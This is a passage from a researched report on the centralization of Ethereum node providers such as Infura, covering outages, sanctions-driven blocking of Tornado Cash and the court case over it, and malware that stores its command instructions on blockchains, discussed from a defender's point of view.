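Other developers objected in the comments under the report. One proposed waiting a week or two after the repair, then marking a later release as critical without identifying the bug. Another thought the team should have quietly warned Infura and Alchemy, and Luongo wanted each major project to have a security contact. A private warning would have taken little effort and would probably have prevented the outage. But it would also have given the largest providers safety information that small operators lacked, which would have given people another reason to rent a node instead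 of running one.

A developer of the cryptocurrency Zcash described a rule that avoids this favouritism, under which every version of Zcash's node software shuts itself down about 16 weeks after release. With such a rule, all the faulty versions of Geth would have stopped by 9 November 2020, two days before the split. Infura's old components would also have stopped unless someone had replaced them, but on a date Infura knew in advance.

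The flaw in Go allows a rough comparison between announced and silent repairs, because the Geth team publicly announced on 11 November that this repair was coming. Infura had moved all its systems for the main Ethereum network to the new version by 16:57 UTC on 13 November, the day after the release, according to its *Emergency Security update to go-ethereum 1.9.24* (2020). It had left some components without the silent repair for 114 days. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of public warnings, since Infura had just suffered a serious outage and promised to follow new releases more closely.

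A later case supports Szilágyi. The Geth team had by then adopted a public policy on disclosing bugs, and in August 2021 it learned of another fault in how Geth handled copied data. According to Geth's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021), the team announced on 18 August that a security release was coming and published it on the 24th. The chain split on the 27th, so operators had three days to install the fix, compared with nearly four months in 2020. A warning therefore helps most when an operator can act on it within a day or two, which is easier for a large provider with engineers on call than for a volunteer.

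### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The 2025 outage came from a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, not from blockchain software. AWS traced it to the DNS records of DynamoDB, a database service, in its Northern Virginia region. DNS translates server names into IP addresses, so without correct records other programs could not find the database, which many of Amazon's own services rely on. Amazon's engineers had identified the fault by 07:38 UTC on 20 October and restored the records by 09:25.

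Infura's disruption lasted longer than that, nearly ten hours in two spells. Infura posted its first notice at 07:16, according to a copy of its log in IsDown's *Outage in Infura* (2025). The original log, Infura's *Polygon Mainnet JSON-RPC API Optimism Mainnet JSON-RPC API Arbitrum Mainnet JSON-RPC API* (2025), records a repair at 10:22, a relapse at 15:40 and a second repair at 22:26. The affected endpoints served Ethereum, Polygon, Optimism, Arbitrum, Linea, Base and Scroll. Most of these are layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum.

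Moralis, another company that supplies applications with blockchain data, had trouble on 11 networks and five test networks. Moralis' *API Service Disruption (AWS Outage)* lists the disruption as lasting from 07:39 to 20:47 UTC, although most of its endpoints were back by 10:43. A developer who switched from Infura to Moralis early that morning would have gained nothing. Node counts had already suggested how much of Ethereum runs on Amazon's servers, and in this outage two competing providers failed within half an hour of each other.

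The outage also took down the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood, according to Parameter's *AWS Outage Exposes Crypto's Centralization Problem as Major Platforms Go Dark* (2025). MetaMask users were exposed because MetaMask connects to Infura by default. The number of users who noticed would have depended on whether MetaMask's backup providers took over, and Infura's log does not include that number.

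Parameter, a minor news site, reports that Ethereum, Bitcoin and Solana continued to operate normally. This is easy to check because every block carries the time of its creation. Its statement that Polygon, Arbitrum and other networks stopped working is more doubtful. Infura's log shows only that Infura's connections to them failed, which would look like a network outage to an Infura customer. Five years earlier, people at first similarly mistook the trouble at Infura for a failure of Ethereum.

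On the day of the outage, Maggie Love, founder of the education project SheFi, wrote that if people cannot connect to Ethereum when Amazon fails, "we are not decentralized", according to Cryptonewz (2025). She was right about access for Infura's customers, but the available evidence suggests that block production did not depend on Amazon in the same way.

### Other outages

Infura has had several smaller failures. In September 2021, a fault in its API for the main Ethereum network was repaired 46 minutes after the first notice, according to Infura's *We are aware of an issue with our Mainnet API* (2021). In October 2022, its connection to Polygon slowed, and OpenZeppelin's service for sending transactions began returning errors to its own customers, who may never have heard of Infura. Infura's *Ethereum Mainnet JSON-RPC API partial outage* (2024) records a partial Ethereum outage in November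 2024. On 8 October 2025, twelve days before the Amazon failure, Infura's Ethereum service had problems for about seven hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Infura* (2025).

On 17 December 2025 a fault in the Polygon network left nodes at several providers stuck at the same time. Polygon released a fix within hours, and most nodes caught up later that night or early the next day. The cause was shared software, as with the Geth bug, but this time several providers were running it, so customers could not count on getting better service by switching providers.

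Providers now also announce urgent upgrades. On 14 January 2026, Quicknode warned customers of possible brief interruptions while it installed a mandatory Geth security release, according to IsDown's *Outage in QuickNode* (2026). The notice classed this maintenance as minor.

### What failover can do

Infura added its failover scheme for Growth and Custom customers between the two large outages. Infura's *What's new in the documentation* lists the scheme from December 2023. Consensys calls the partner companies the Decentralized Infrastructure Network, which launched with 18 members.

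Customers on those two plans have to turn failover on. At 07:51 on the day of the Amazon outage, Infura told those who had done so that it would forward their traffic, and asked anyone on the two plans who was still cut off to contact support. An hour later it reported damage to its infrastructure "across all tiers". Infura published no figures on how many forwarded requests succeeded, so it isn't clear how well failover worked. Customers on cheaper plans had to arrange their own backup or wait.

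Failover normally starts when an endpoint stops responding, so in 2020 it might have missed nodes on the abandoned chain, which could still return normal-looking answers. To notice the problem, an application had to request the same block from two sources and compare the replies. Binance's staff saw two block explorers, Etherscan and Blockchair, showing different data after block 11234873, and CoinDesk reported that conflicting transactions also appeared on the exchange's own node. Software can detect such a conflict in seconds, but someone still has to work out which chain will survive. An exchange that sends coins or accepts a deposit on the wrong chain may lose money when the network discards those blocks, so an hour's pause was a sensible precaution.

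Under Infura's failover scheme, Infura decides when to forward a request. This helps when Infura's nodes fail, but it would not help a customer whom Infura had decided to turn away. To guard against that, a developer has to put the second endpoint in the application itself, ideally from a company that uses a different cloud region and different node software. Automatic switching also adds a risk, because an attacker who can disable the honest endpoints may be able to make an application switch to a dishonest one.

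### From an outage to a refusal

In 2018 Infura's co-founder Michael Wuehler conceded that if every dApp used Infura and "we decided to turn that off, then we could". The 2020 outage was a partial, unintended test of such a shutdown. It showed that a sudden, general shutdown at one provider would disable popular wallets and websites within about an hour, while the blockchain would keep running and other providers' customers would keep their access.

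The outages are a poor guide to what would happen in the weeks after a provider refused service. Infura's customers knew that its engineers were working to restore the service, and for most of them waiting was easier than moving. Infura still ranked first in the crawl of early 2023, more than two years after the split, but this may show only that developers will tolerate a few hours of downtime every year or two. A developer whom Infura had cut off for good would have a strong reason to open an account elsewhere the same day. For people able to switch, a refusal would probably do less lasting harm than the outages suggest.

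The outages may understate the risk for some users. In November 2020 rival providers were working and wanted new customers. If a government ordered companies to stop serving someone, the order could bind several providers at once, and all of them might refuse that person. Accidents also reveal little about whether a provider can single out particular people, because they affect everyone who depends on the broken system. Infura came closest to doing so in 2020, when it turned away core accounts, one group of its paying or registered customers, for part of an afternoon while it restored service. It used the same kind of control that it would need to exclude a customer permanently.

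Users can also mistake an outage for a deliberate cutoff, or a cutoff for an outage. Infura's *Multiple networks RPC outage* (2024) records that during a fault on several networks on 28 October 2024, some customers received the message "401 Unauthorized: account disabled". Nobody had disabled their accounts, which they could infer from the status page because it listed the message as part of the outage. A customer whom Infura had cut off might see the same message on a day with no listed outage, and could lose hours waiting for a repair.

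## The record of sanctions and country blocks

Sanctions have led Infura to turn people away deliberately. In March 2022, its block on places under United States sanctions spread by mistake to Venezuela. In August 2022, it closed the accounts of Tornado Cash, a service that conceals where cryptocurrency came from. Press reports called both actions "blocking", although the first applied to locations and the second to one service's accounts.

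### Three kinds of blocking

If a provider closes a customer's account, every web page or program that uses that customer's API key loses its connection, wherever its users live. Until the customer signs up with another provider, those users have to reach the smart contracts some other way.

A provider can also refuse requests from a country. It looks up the sender's IP address in a directory that matches ranges of addresses to places, and returns an error if the place is on its blocklist. The block applies to everyone there, including visitors, on every application that uses the provider, whatever they are trying to do.

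Finally, a provider can refuse requests that name a particular address or contract. In a balance lookup, the address is in plain text. The provider has to decode a signed transaction to find the address, but this is easy because signing does not encrypt the transaction. A filter that checks only the recipient will miss a payment to an unlisted contract that then calls a listed one. To catch that, the provider would have to simulate each transaction before passing it on.

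Infura has acknowledged closing accounts and refusing service to some countries. There is less evidence about Alchemy, and it concerns only Tornado Cash's connection. The reports from 2022 do not show that either company filtered requests by address. MetaMask did none of these things itself, but users who kept its default settings lost their connection when Infura refused them service.

### The error of March 2022

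On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, people in Venezuela found that MetaMask had stopped working. The Block's *Venezuelan users of crypto wallet MetaMask say they can no longer access* reported that users in Iran and Lebanon also seemed to have lost access. According to CoinDesk's *MetaMask, Infura Block ‘Certain Areas’ Amid Crypto Sanctions Fury* (2022), Consensys said in a notice that MetaMask and Infura were unavailable "in certain jurisdictions due to legal compliance". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *MetaMask and Infura block Venezuelan users, at least briefly* (2022) pointed out that the notice named neither the places nor the laws.

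The message in the notice, which many people took as the explanation, was nearly a year old. The Block's *A look at MetaMask, Infura, OpenSea and the countries they do not* traced it back to at least April 2021. Infura instead said that, while updating its settings for new sanctions, it had "mistakenly configured the settings more broadly than they needed to be". It corrected them and restored access for many of its users.

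A spokesperson then listed the places Infura intentionally blocked: Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, and the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine. The list did not include Venezuela or Lebanon. Because it included Iran, Infura had probably meant to block the Iranians who complained that day. The list follows US policy and may have changed since 2022.

The mistake did not last long, but one change to a company's settings had removed the default connection for a whole country. Venezuelans could not tell whether the block was an error or a policy, because the public notice did not say which countries it covered. People on Twitter recommended using a VPN to get around it.

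MetaMask changed its help page to say that only Infura was unavailable in some places. It told The Block that a wallet, like a web browser, cannot detect which country its user is in. The software has no built-in way to do this, but a program can get its approximate location from an outside server, so MetaMask's position reflects a choice as well as a technical limit. The distinction between Infura and MetaMask made little difference to Venezuelans using the default settings, because their wallets stopped working either way.

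### How Tornado Cash works

Anyone can see every payment on Ethereum, so an employer who pays a salary to an address can watch what the employee does with it. Tornado Cash breaks the link between the address that deposits money and the address that withdraws it by using smart contracts called pools, each of which accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ether or 100 ether. The depositor keeps a secret code and can later use it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. If a thousand people have each put 1 ether into a pool, an observer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing who made a given withdrawal, but a pool with only one depositor provides no privacy.

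A new address has no ether to pay the network fee for the withdrawal, and sending it some from the old address would reveal the link between the two. Intermediaries called relayers submit the withdrawal and pay the fee, then deduct the fee and their own charge from the amount withdrawn.

The developers put the first contracts on Ethereum in 2019 and could at first change them. They gave up that power in 2020, according to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the federal appeals court opinion that later decided the users' case. More than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made at least twenty contracts, including the pools, permanently unchangeable. After that, nobody could switch the pools off or exclude anyone from them.

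### The listing and the providers' response

On 8 August 2022 the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs sanctions for the US Treasury, put Tornado Cash on its list of blocked persons. The entry covered the website tornado.cash and 44 blockchain addresses. OFAC stated that criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking organisation backed by North Korea. *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the entry as OFAC's first listing of a software protocol that was not an organisation.

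The Tornado Cash listing took effect at 10:30 a.m. New York time. The Block's *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* (2022) appeared 21 hours later. Bill Hughes, a lawyer at Consensys, told The Block that the Tornado Cash website had sent its requests to Ethereum through Infura. Because Consensys was a US company, he said, "we were required to terminate those accounts and sever our relationship with Tornado.Cash".

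Alchemy's part is less certain. The Block reported that both companies had disabled the website's access, but its source was a Twitter user called 0xdev0, and it printed no statement from Alchemy. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, adds that Tornado Cash's official account confirmed the loss of both connections. The account's owners were in a position to know, so Alchemy probably cut the website off, but its reasons and the exact measure it took are not on record, unlike Infura's.

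Early reports also confused different kinds of blocking. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business site, wrote that both providers were refusing RPC requests to Tornado Cash, which suggests that they were checking which contract each request named. The Block later issued a correction saying the providers had blocked API access, not RPC access. The correction is not very clear, since customers send RPC requests through a provider's API. But it fits Hughes's account, in which Infura closed the website's accounts and did not interfere with other customers' requests.

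Some Twitter users reported that they could still use Tornado Cash from a command-line program, which sends typed instructions to the contracts without a website. Neither news report specifies which node they used. If it was Infura's, Infura wasn't filtering by contract, but if it was their own or another company's, their success shows only that the contracts were still running. More than two years later, Willett noted that the pools remained open to anyone with an internet connection.

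The service lost its node access, and its website, email and account on the code-hosting site GitHub also went offline. Bringing it back as its users knew it would therefore have required someone to host the website again, as well as a new API key from another node provider. Blockworks' *Treasury’s Tornado Cash Sanctions Have Companies Stepping Back From Users* reported that the stablecoin company Circle had also frozen about 75,000 USDC belonging to Tornado Cash users.

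### What the law required

OFAC acts under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Once OFAC lists someone, people and companies in the United States may not deal with that person and must freeze any of the person's property they hold. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) advised holders of frozen cryptocurrency to report it within ten business days and every year afterwards.

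The ban on dealings with listed parties affected Infura far more than the duty to freeze their property, because Infura held no funds for Tornado Cash. OFAC had listed the Tornado Cash website by name, and the website was Infura's customer. A US company that kept serving it would have been doing business with a listed party, so Hughes's claim that Infura had to close the accounts is persuasive.

It was much less clear whether Infura also had to stop strangers from reaching the contracts. Crowell & Moring read the ban as covering direct and indirect interactions and warned of civil or criminal action. It advised cryptocurrency businesses to screen for all 44 addresses. Orrick cautioned that even OFAC's list of addresses might be incomplete. A company following this advice had good reason to refuse more requests than the law required.

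If passing on a transaction counted as dealing with Tornado Cash, as a broad reading of the sanctions implied, every American who ran an Ethereum node at home was in breach. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that about 7,500 nodes kept a copy of the ledger at the time. Every one of them processed the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. In September 2022 OFAC explained that people could still interact with the open-source code, but not with its functions for pooling and moving money. A hosted node that returns a pool's balance falls somewhere between the permitted and prohibited uses, and nobody tested the point in court.

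### The users' lawsuit

Users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury in Texas on 8 September 2022, according to Dechert's *OFAC Sanctions Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). Two months later OFAC replaced its listing with one that described Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of the holders of its token, TORN, who can vote on some optional features but cannot alter the pools. In August 2023 the district court ruled for the Treasury, holding that this organisation was a "person", that the smart contracts were property and that the organisation had an interest in them.

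On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Don Willett's opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "property", which is something a person can own. Owning a thing involves being able to control it or keep others away from it. Since 2020 nobody had been able to do either with the pools, so they were not property and OFAC had no power to block them.

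The Treasury also relied on OFAC's regulations, which define property to include contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a person who uses an unchangeable program is dealing only with code. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. On services, the opinion treats the pools as a tool that a person uses, not as work that someone performs for another.

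The ruling covered only contracts that nobody can change, and the court expressly left open whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list. Infura's decision to close the website's accounts depended on that question. If there was such an organisation and the website belonged to it, Infura might have had to end the relationship even though OFAC could not block the contracts themselves. The ruling does help a provider that only passes on other people's requests to an unchangeable contract, because the contract is not property that anyone has to block.

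### The delisting and what remains

The Treasury chose not to appeal and took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains. Its stated reason was a review of the "novel legal and policy issues", according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*. In its *Notice* (2025), the Treasury told the Texas court about the delisting and argued that there was no case left to decide because the users now had everything they could ask for. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* recounts that the users objected within days that OFAC could not escape a judgment this way. A judgment would protect them better because OFAC might later relist a name it had removed voluntarily.

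Providers still have to obey the rest of OFAC's sanctions list. OFAC (2025) kept Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's founders, on the list with eight Ethereum addresses under its North Korea sanctions, so US companies may not do business with him. The Treasury also advised Americans to be careful with transactions that might benefit North Korea or malicious hackers (WorldECR, 2025).

A node provider can infer more from some requests involving these addresses than from others. Anyone can look up the balance of Semenov's addresses, and a journalist or an exchange's compliance department is at least as likely to do so as he is. Refusing such a lookup would withhold public information from people who are not on the list. But only someone who holds the key to one of his addresses can sign a transaction from it, so a provider that passes on such a transaction is handling business for a listed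 person or for somebody using his key. The case for refusing the transaction is much stronger, although the notice does not mention node providers.

### How use changed after the listing

Brownworth and his co-authors examined Tornado Cash's four ether pools (0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether) from January 2020 to December 2023. They used public blockchain records to count weekly deposits and withdrawals, and compared the averages before and after the listing.

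Weekly transactions on Tornado Cash fell by 72% after the sanctions listing. Deposits dropped from about 1,184 a week to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The market value of its token, TORN, fell by about 60% within days. It had peaked the day before the announcement, which suggests that traders did not expect the listing.

Brownworth and colleagues also report that the pools' balances rose again after a rush of withdrawals in August 2022. In every pool except the largest, the average balance was higher after the listing than before it. The 10-ether pool, for example, held about 1,627 ether more on average. The largest, the 100-ether pool, held about 4,314 ether less, a drop larger than the gains in the other three combined.

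The recovery is weaker than it sounds because the "before" average includes the early months of 2020, when the pools were new and still filling up. A later average could exceed it without returning to the level of July 2022. The study's figures suggest that the pools did not fully return to that level. After the listing, withdrawals averaged 341 a week and deposits 307, so more deposits left the pools than entered them between August 2022 and the end of 2023.

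The paper marks the results for individual pools as highly significant, but this adds little because their standard errors, which normally show how far chance might have moved an estimate, are practically zero. That appears to be a by-product of grouping the data into four pools and then giving each pool its own estimate. The 72% fall is so large that it hardly needs a significance test, but the smaller changes in pool balances do need one, and the reader can't tell how much of them is noise.

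There is also no comparison group, because all four pools were under the same sanctions. The transaction counts were not adjusted for the general slump in cryptocurrency in 2022. Some of the fall would probably have happened without the sanctions.

### Why the data cannot isolate node providers

The blockchain records only the transactions that reached it, and it doesn't record which endpoint they came through. Only the providers' own logs could show how many people opened the website, got an error and gave up.

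The node providers, GitHub and Circle acted within about a day of the Tornado Cash listing, and the website went down in the same period. Dutch authorities arrested a Tornado Cash developer two days after the listing, and some large exchanges began refusing transactions that involved the listed addresses. These events happened too close together for weekly counts to separate their effects. Many users must also have stopped using Tornado Cash because they were afraid of breaking the law, and a working Infura connection would not have brought them back.

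New deposit addresses fell by 76%, almost the same as the 74% fall in deposits. If the loss of an easy website had mainly driven away beginners, new addresses should have fallen clearly more than deposits. This comparison is weak evidence, since experienced users also create new addresses, but it does not suggest that the obstacles stopped casual users and spared skilled ones.

The study gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the node providers' refusal. Tornado Cash kept more than a quarter of its usual traffic even with its website gone and the providers, exchanges and US government all against it, so the refusal did not stop determined people from using the service.

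### Refusals further along the chain

A transaction that node providers let through still has to be included in a block. Since September 2022, most validators have used blocks assembled by specialists called builders, who choose the transactions. The twelve builders that Brownworth and his co-authors followed produced 79% of blocks, so they could also have become a chokepoint.

At first, builders as a group did not exclude Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks containing them rose. By the end of August 2023, after the district court's ruling on the 17th, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including them. From then until early December, one company, Titan Builder, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the twelve builders accepted. Titan had built 10.6% of blocks since it started in February.

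Brownworth and colleagues call this fragile, and it would have been if Titan had also stopped. While Titan continued, refusal by nearly nine tenths of the market delayed these payments only slightly. If Titan builds about one block in nine or ten, and a block appears every 12 seconds, a transaction that only Titan accepts waits just under two minutes on average (12 ÷ 0.106 ≈ 113 seconds). In an earlier study, before most large builders withdrew, Wahrstätter and colleagues found delays of only seconds.

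The timing of the ruling suggests that legal certainty matters more to some companies than the listing. The same builders had accepted Tornado Cash transactions for months while the users' lawsuit was undecided. Infura did not wait for a court, probably because, unlike the builders, it had a listed party as a customer.

Two large validators, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a shorter article by two of the study's authors, notes that blocks with these transactions paid 15–23% less in fees. The article infers that these validators value open access for its own sake. They may, but a validator that never checked its blocks for listed addresses would behave the same way. The data also does not show where validators are based, so it cannot show whether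 any of them broke US law.

### The case for and against compliance

A US company has reason to comply with sanctions because it could be penalized if it doesn't. Consensys would have risked its whole business for one customer. Crowell & Moring cited a $60 million penalty against the operator of Helix, an earlier mixer, although he ran the service himself rather than supplying it.

The public also had an interest in stopping money laundering through mixers. The court that ruled against the Treasury accepted that North Korea used mixers to launder stolen cryptocurrency and spent the proceeds on weapons. More than 65% of the cryptocurrency it stole passed through mixers in 2021, up from 42% the year before.

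An incomplete block can still hinder launderers. A mixer hides a thief only among its other users, so if ordinary people leave, the thief becomes easier to trace even though the contracts still work. The pool whose balance was lower after the listing was the largest one, which is the most useful for moving large sums. Making thieves easier to trace is the best practical argument for a provider's refusal, because it doesn't require the provider to stop them, but it works by taking privacy away from people who have done nothing wrong.

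One of the plaintiffs, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without drawing the attention of Russian hackers. Another, Kevin Vitale, turned to it after someone connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. According to the court, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering; the rest had no known tie. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency lobbying group, argued that "a smart contract is a robot, not a person" and objected that OFAC was punishing a technology.

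A refusal by a node provider also does the most harm to people it isn't meant to stop. A state-backed hacking group can run its own node, but someone in Caracas with a phone may not know what an endpoint is. The appeals court repeated the plaintiffs' point that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. US sanctions apply mainly to Americans and to business in the United States, but all visitors to the Tornado Cash website lost the Infura connection, including those abroad.

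These objections are stronger against country blocks and address filters than against closing a listed customer's account. Closing an account ends one business relationship, and the customer can look for a supplier that US law does not bind. A country block penalises people for where they live, although a US provider has little choice about blocking the places under the strictest sanctions. An address filter would apply OFAC's list to every user of every application the provider serves, and it has the weakest legal basis of the three.

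Infura acted within a day, but the appeals court took more than two years to find that OFAC had exceeded its powers over the pools. A provider that waits for legal certainty risks prosecution, so it will usually refuse service first, and users lose access even if the government turns out to be wrong.

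## Malware that depends on node providers

Many people stopped using Tornado Cash once it became legally risky. People who spread malware are already breaking the law, so a node provider's refusal to serve them works only if it technically blocks them. Some of them now store instructions for their malware on public blockchains, where no hosting company can delete them, but an infected computer still has to fetch the instructions through somebody's node. On 16 October 2025 Google published two reports on groups that do this, one of which describes what happened when Google asked the intermediaries to act.

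### Instructions that nobody can delete

After infecting a computer, malware usually contacts its operators to receive commands or download more programs. Traditionally, it connects to an ordinary server, which the police or the hosting company can shut down. The people behind ClearFake, a scam that shows visitors to hacked websites a fake browser update, kept their files with Cloudflare until Cloudflare blocked the accounts. They then moved the files to BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that Binance launched (Krebs on Security, 2023). Security researchers call this method EtherHiding.

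The operators can change their instructions even though a smart contract's code is permanent. Magee, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *New Group on the Block*, explain that the code can include a function for replacing the data the contract stores. The operator's wallet signs a transaction that calls this function with, for example, a new web address, and every node records the new value. Only someone with the wallet's key can do this. A typical update cost the group that Magee and colleagues studied between $0.25 and $1.50. A court can order a company to erase a file from its server, but erasing the contract's data would require the network's nodes to depart from their own rules.

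To fetch the instructions, the malware sends a read request, as a wallet does to check a balance. One node runs the contract's function on its own copy of the state and returns the result. The read is free and leaves no record on the blockchain, so only the node's operator can count the victims. The operator can do this because each request arrives with the IP address of an infected computer or of a visitor to a hacked website.

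A script in a web page cannot join a blockchain's peer-to-peer network, so it must contain the address of an endpoint and send its request there. For this reason, a reader commenting under the Krebs article in 2023 doubted that the method was as safe from takedowns as security researchers claimed. The reader pointed out that the endpoint's operator could refuse requests for that one contract, and the criminals would then have to move, as they would from any other host.

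### Google's two groups

Magee and colleagues describe a financially motivated group that Google calls UNC5142 and links to ClearFake. The group planted scripts in vulnerable websites, and by June 2025 Google had found about 14,000 affected web pages. The scripts connected each visitor's browser to BNB Smart Chain through a free public RPC endpoint on Binance's domain. From late 2024 the group used three smart contracts in sequence. The first held the address of the second, so the group could replace later stages without editing the hacked pages again.

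The other group, UNC5342, works for North Korea. Its members pose as recruiters and send software developers a coding test containing malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency. *DPRK Adopts EtherHiding* (Kojusner, Wallace and Dobson, 2025) reports that the group had used the method since February 2025 and that Google had not seen a state use it before. In the first four months, the group updated one of its contracts more than 20 times, at an average cost of $1.37 per update.

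UNC5342's malware read the data through blockchain explorers instead of RPC endpoints. An explorer copies the chain into a searchable database and can list every transaction an address has sent, which standard RPC requests cannot do. The group needed these lists because it stored part of its data in ordinary Ethereum transactions rather than in a contract. The malware queried several explorers at once, probably so that it would still work if one of them failed.

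The malware accessed one explorer with a free key meant for developers trying out the service. The key's usage limits were strict but high enough for an operation that needed only a few small reads from each victim. Because anyone may use this key, revoking it would also have cut off honest developers.

Kojusner and colleagues conclude that both groups were using "permissioned services to interact with permissionless blockchains", and that the services could block the requests or suspend accounts.

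### How the services responded

Google contacted the explorer services that UNC5342 used. According to Kojusner and colleagues, some acted quickly against the malware, but several others did not respond. Kojusner and colleagues do not name the services or say how many were in each group, nor do they describe what the cooperative ones did or whether infections fell afterwards. Their report is good evidence that cooperation was uneven, but it cannot show how much the group was hindered when only some services acted.

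Google saw no activity by UNC5142 after late July 2025. Magee and colleagues suggest that the group had paused or changed its methods. They do not mention the endpoint's operator cutting the group off, so the inactivity does not show that this happened.

In 2023 the team behind BNB Smart Chain told Krebs on Security that it had blacklisted every address associated with the ClearFake malware and developed a model to detect similar contracts in future. In November 2024 UNC5142 created a new set of contracts on the same chain, and the hacked pages read them through the endpoint on Binance's domain. The 2023 blacklist could not have included these contracts, and the detection model either missed them or did not cause the endpoint to refuse the requests.

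This kind of malware should be easy for a provider to block. Each request includes the contract's address in plain text, and almost nobody except the malware and the researchers studying it has a reason to read that contract. Unlike a country block, a filter would spare other customers, and it would protect the people whose requests it refused. The operators could create another contract for a small fee, but copies of the malware already in use would still contain the old address. UNC5142 kept its first contract unchanged, which saved the group work but gave providers a single address to block.

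The legal doubts about filtering Tornado Cash also apply less to malware, because a provider that blocks a contract full of malware does not take a financial tool away from lawful users. The main obstacle is that blocking works only if every provider on the malware's list does it.

### Lists of nine, fourteen and fifty endpoints

APNIC's *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024) describes Smargaft, a network of infected machines that carried the addresses of 14 RPC servers. The article notes that Binance's official nodes were blocked in China, but several public ones still worked there.

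On 5 December 2025, seven weeks after Google's reports, the security company Sysdig recovered a more elaborate program from a hacked web application. Sysdig's *EtherRAT* (2025) says that the program sends the same request to nine public Ethereum endpoints every five minutes and uses the answer most of them return. Sysdig found similarities to North Korean malware but could not confirm who wrote the program.

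If one of the nine providers refuses, the program still gets eight answers. If one returns a false address, perhaps to divert infected machines to a server that defenders control, the other eight outvote it. But a false address would be more likely to win if other providers refused. If six refused and two returned the same false address, those two would probably outvote the ninth.

If each of the nine providers had a 90% chance of blocking the contract after receiving a notice, and each decided independently, all nine would block it only 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). With 50 independent providers, the chance would be about 0.5%. Google's experience suggests that 90% is too high, since several services did not reply. But providers may not decide independently. A court order or a shared blocklist could lead many of them to refuse on the same day, and the malware would then have no working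 address through which to get a new one.

Neither Infura nor Alchemy is named in any of the nine endpoints, probably because both normally require registration and could close the account behind any key found in the malware. If both companies had refused to serve this program, that would not have stopped it, however large their share of ordinary traffic.

Aeternum, a program that criminals can buy to control infected computers, takes its instructions from the Polygon blockchain. The Hacker News' *Aeternum C2 Botnet Stores Encrypted Commands on Polygon Blockchain to Evade Takedown* (2026) reports that the program costs $200 and that a dollar pays for 100 to 150 commands. Infected machines can use more than 50 RPC endpoints, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Aeternum Botnet Shifts Command Control to Polygon Blockchain*, but that figure comes from the seller's own material and may be exaggerated.

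Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a copy of Aeternum and confirmed that it depends on public RPC endpoints. The copy used 22 contracts, so a provider would have had to block all 22. It also downloaded files from GitHub and sent information about the infected computer through Telegram. Either GitHub or Telegram could have interrupted the operation without help from a node provider.

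Malware that uses several providers can be as easy to stop as malware that uses only one. VMRay's *threat intelligence insights pivoting off the blockchain* describes a campaign whose first stage used one provider's endpoint and whose later stages used another's. Unless each stage had a backup, either provider could have stopped the attack by refusing the malware's requests.

### Cases in 2026

The security firm eSentire investigated an EtherRAT infection at a retail company in March 2026 and recognised the contract from attacks on several of its other customers. In May, Trend Micro analysed an intrusion that used four contracts on BNB Smart Chain, all created from one wallet. The oldest had been on the chain for nearly a year.

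Netskope's *Malware on the Blockchain*, published on 3 September 2026, reports more than 5,400 hacked websites that read instructions from BNB Smart Chain's test network. Developers use this copy of the chain for experiments, and its coins are free, so the malware's operators avoid even the main network's small fees. The number of affected sites had risen since the spring to more than 300 each weekday. At least some of the test network's endpoints must therefore have been serving the malware nearly a year after Google's reports.

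In a variant from July 2026, which researchers attribute to North Korea, the operators send an empty payment to an invented address, part of which encodes the location of their server, instead of using a contract or a message inside a transaction. The Hacker News' *Trojanized npm Packages Employ NullReceiver Tactic to Decode C2 IP from Blockchain* (2026) cites researchers who regard this as harder to track because the destination can change with every payment, although all 68 payments in the first weeks went to the same address. But the malware still has to look up the payments from one fixed wallet, so a provider can refuse requests that name that wallet.

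Chainalysis' *EtherHiding & Blockchain Dead Drops* (2026) counts more than 15 campaigns that use such methods and reports that activity grew 5.2-fold in a year. State-backed groups, including North Korean and Iranian ones, now account for most of it. The paper also reports a 440% rise since the release of powerful Chinese AI models that anyone can use to write malicious code, though the timing alone does not show that the models caused the increase. Chainalysis sells blockchain analysis to investigators, so it benefits if customers think the problem is large and growing.

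Companies can protect their own computers without waiting for providers to act. Kojusner and colleagues suggest that administrators use Google's browser management product to block the addresses of blockchain nodes, and Netskope advises blocking all the test network's endpoints, not only the main one. A company that never uses a blockchain loses nothing by doing this, but it protects only its own computers.

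### Google's case against running a node

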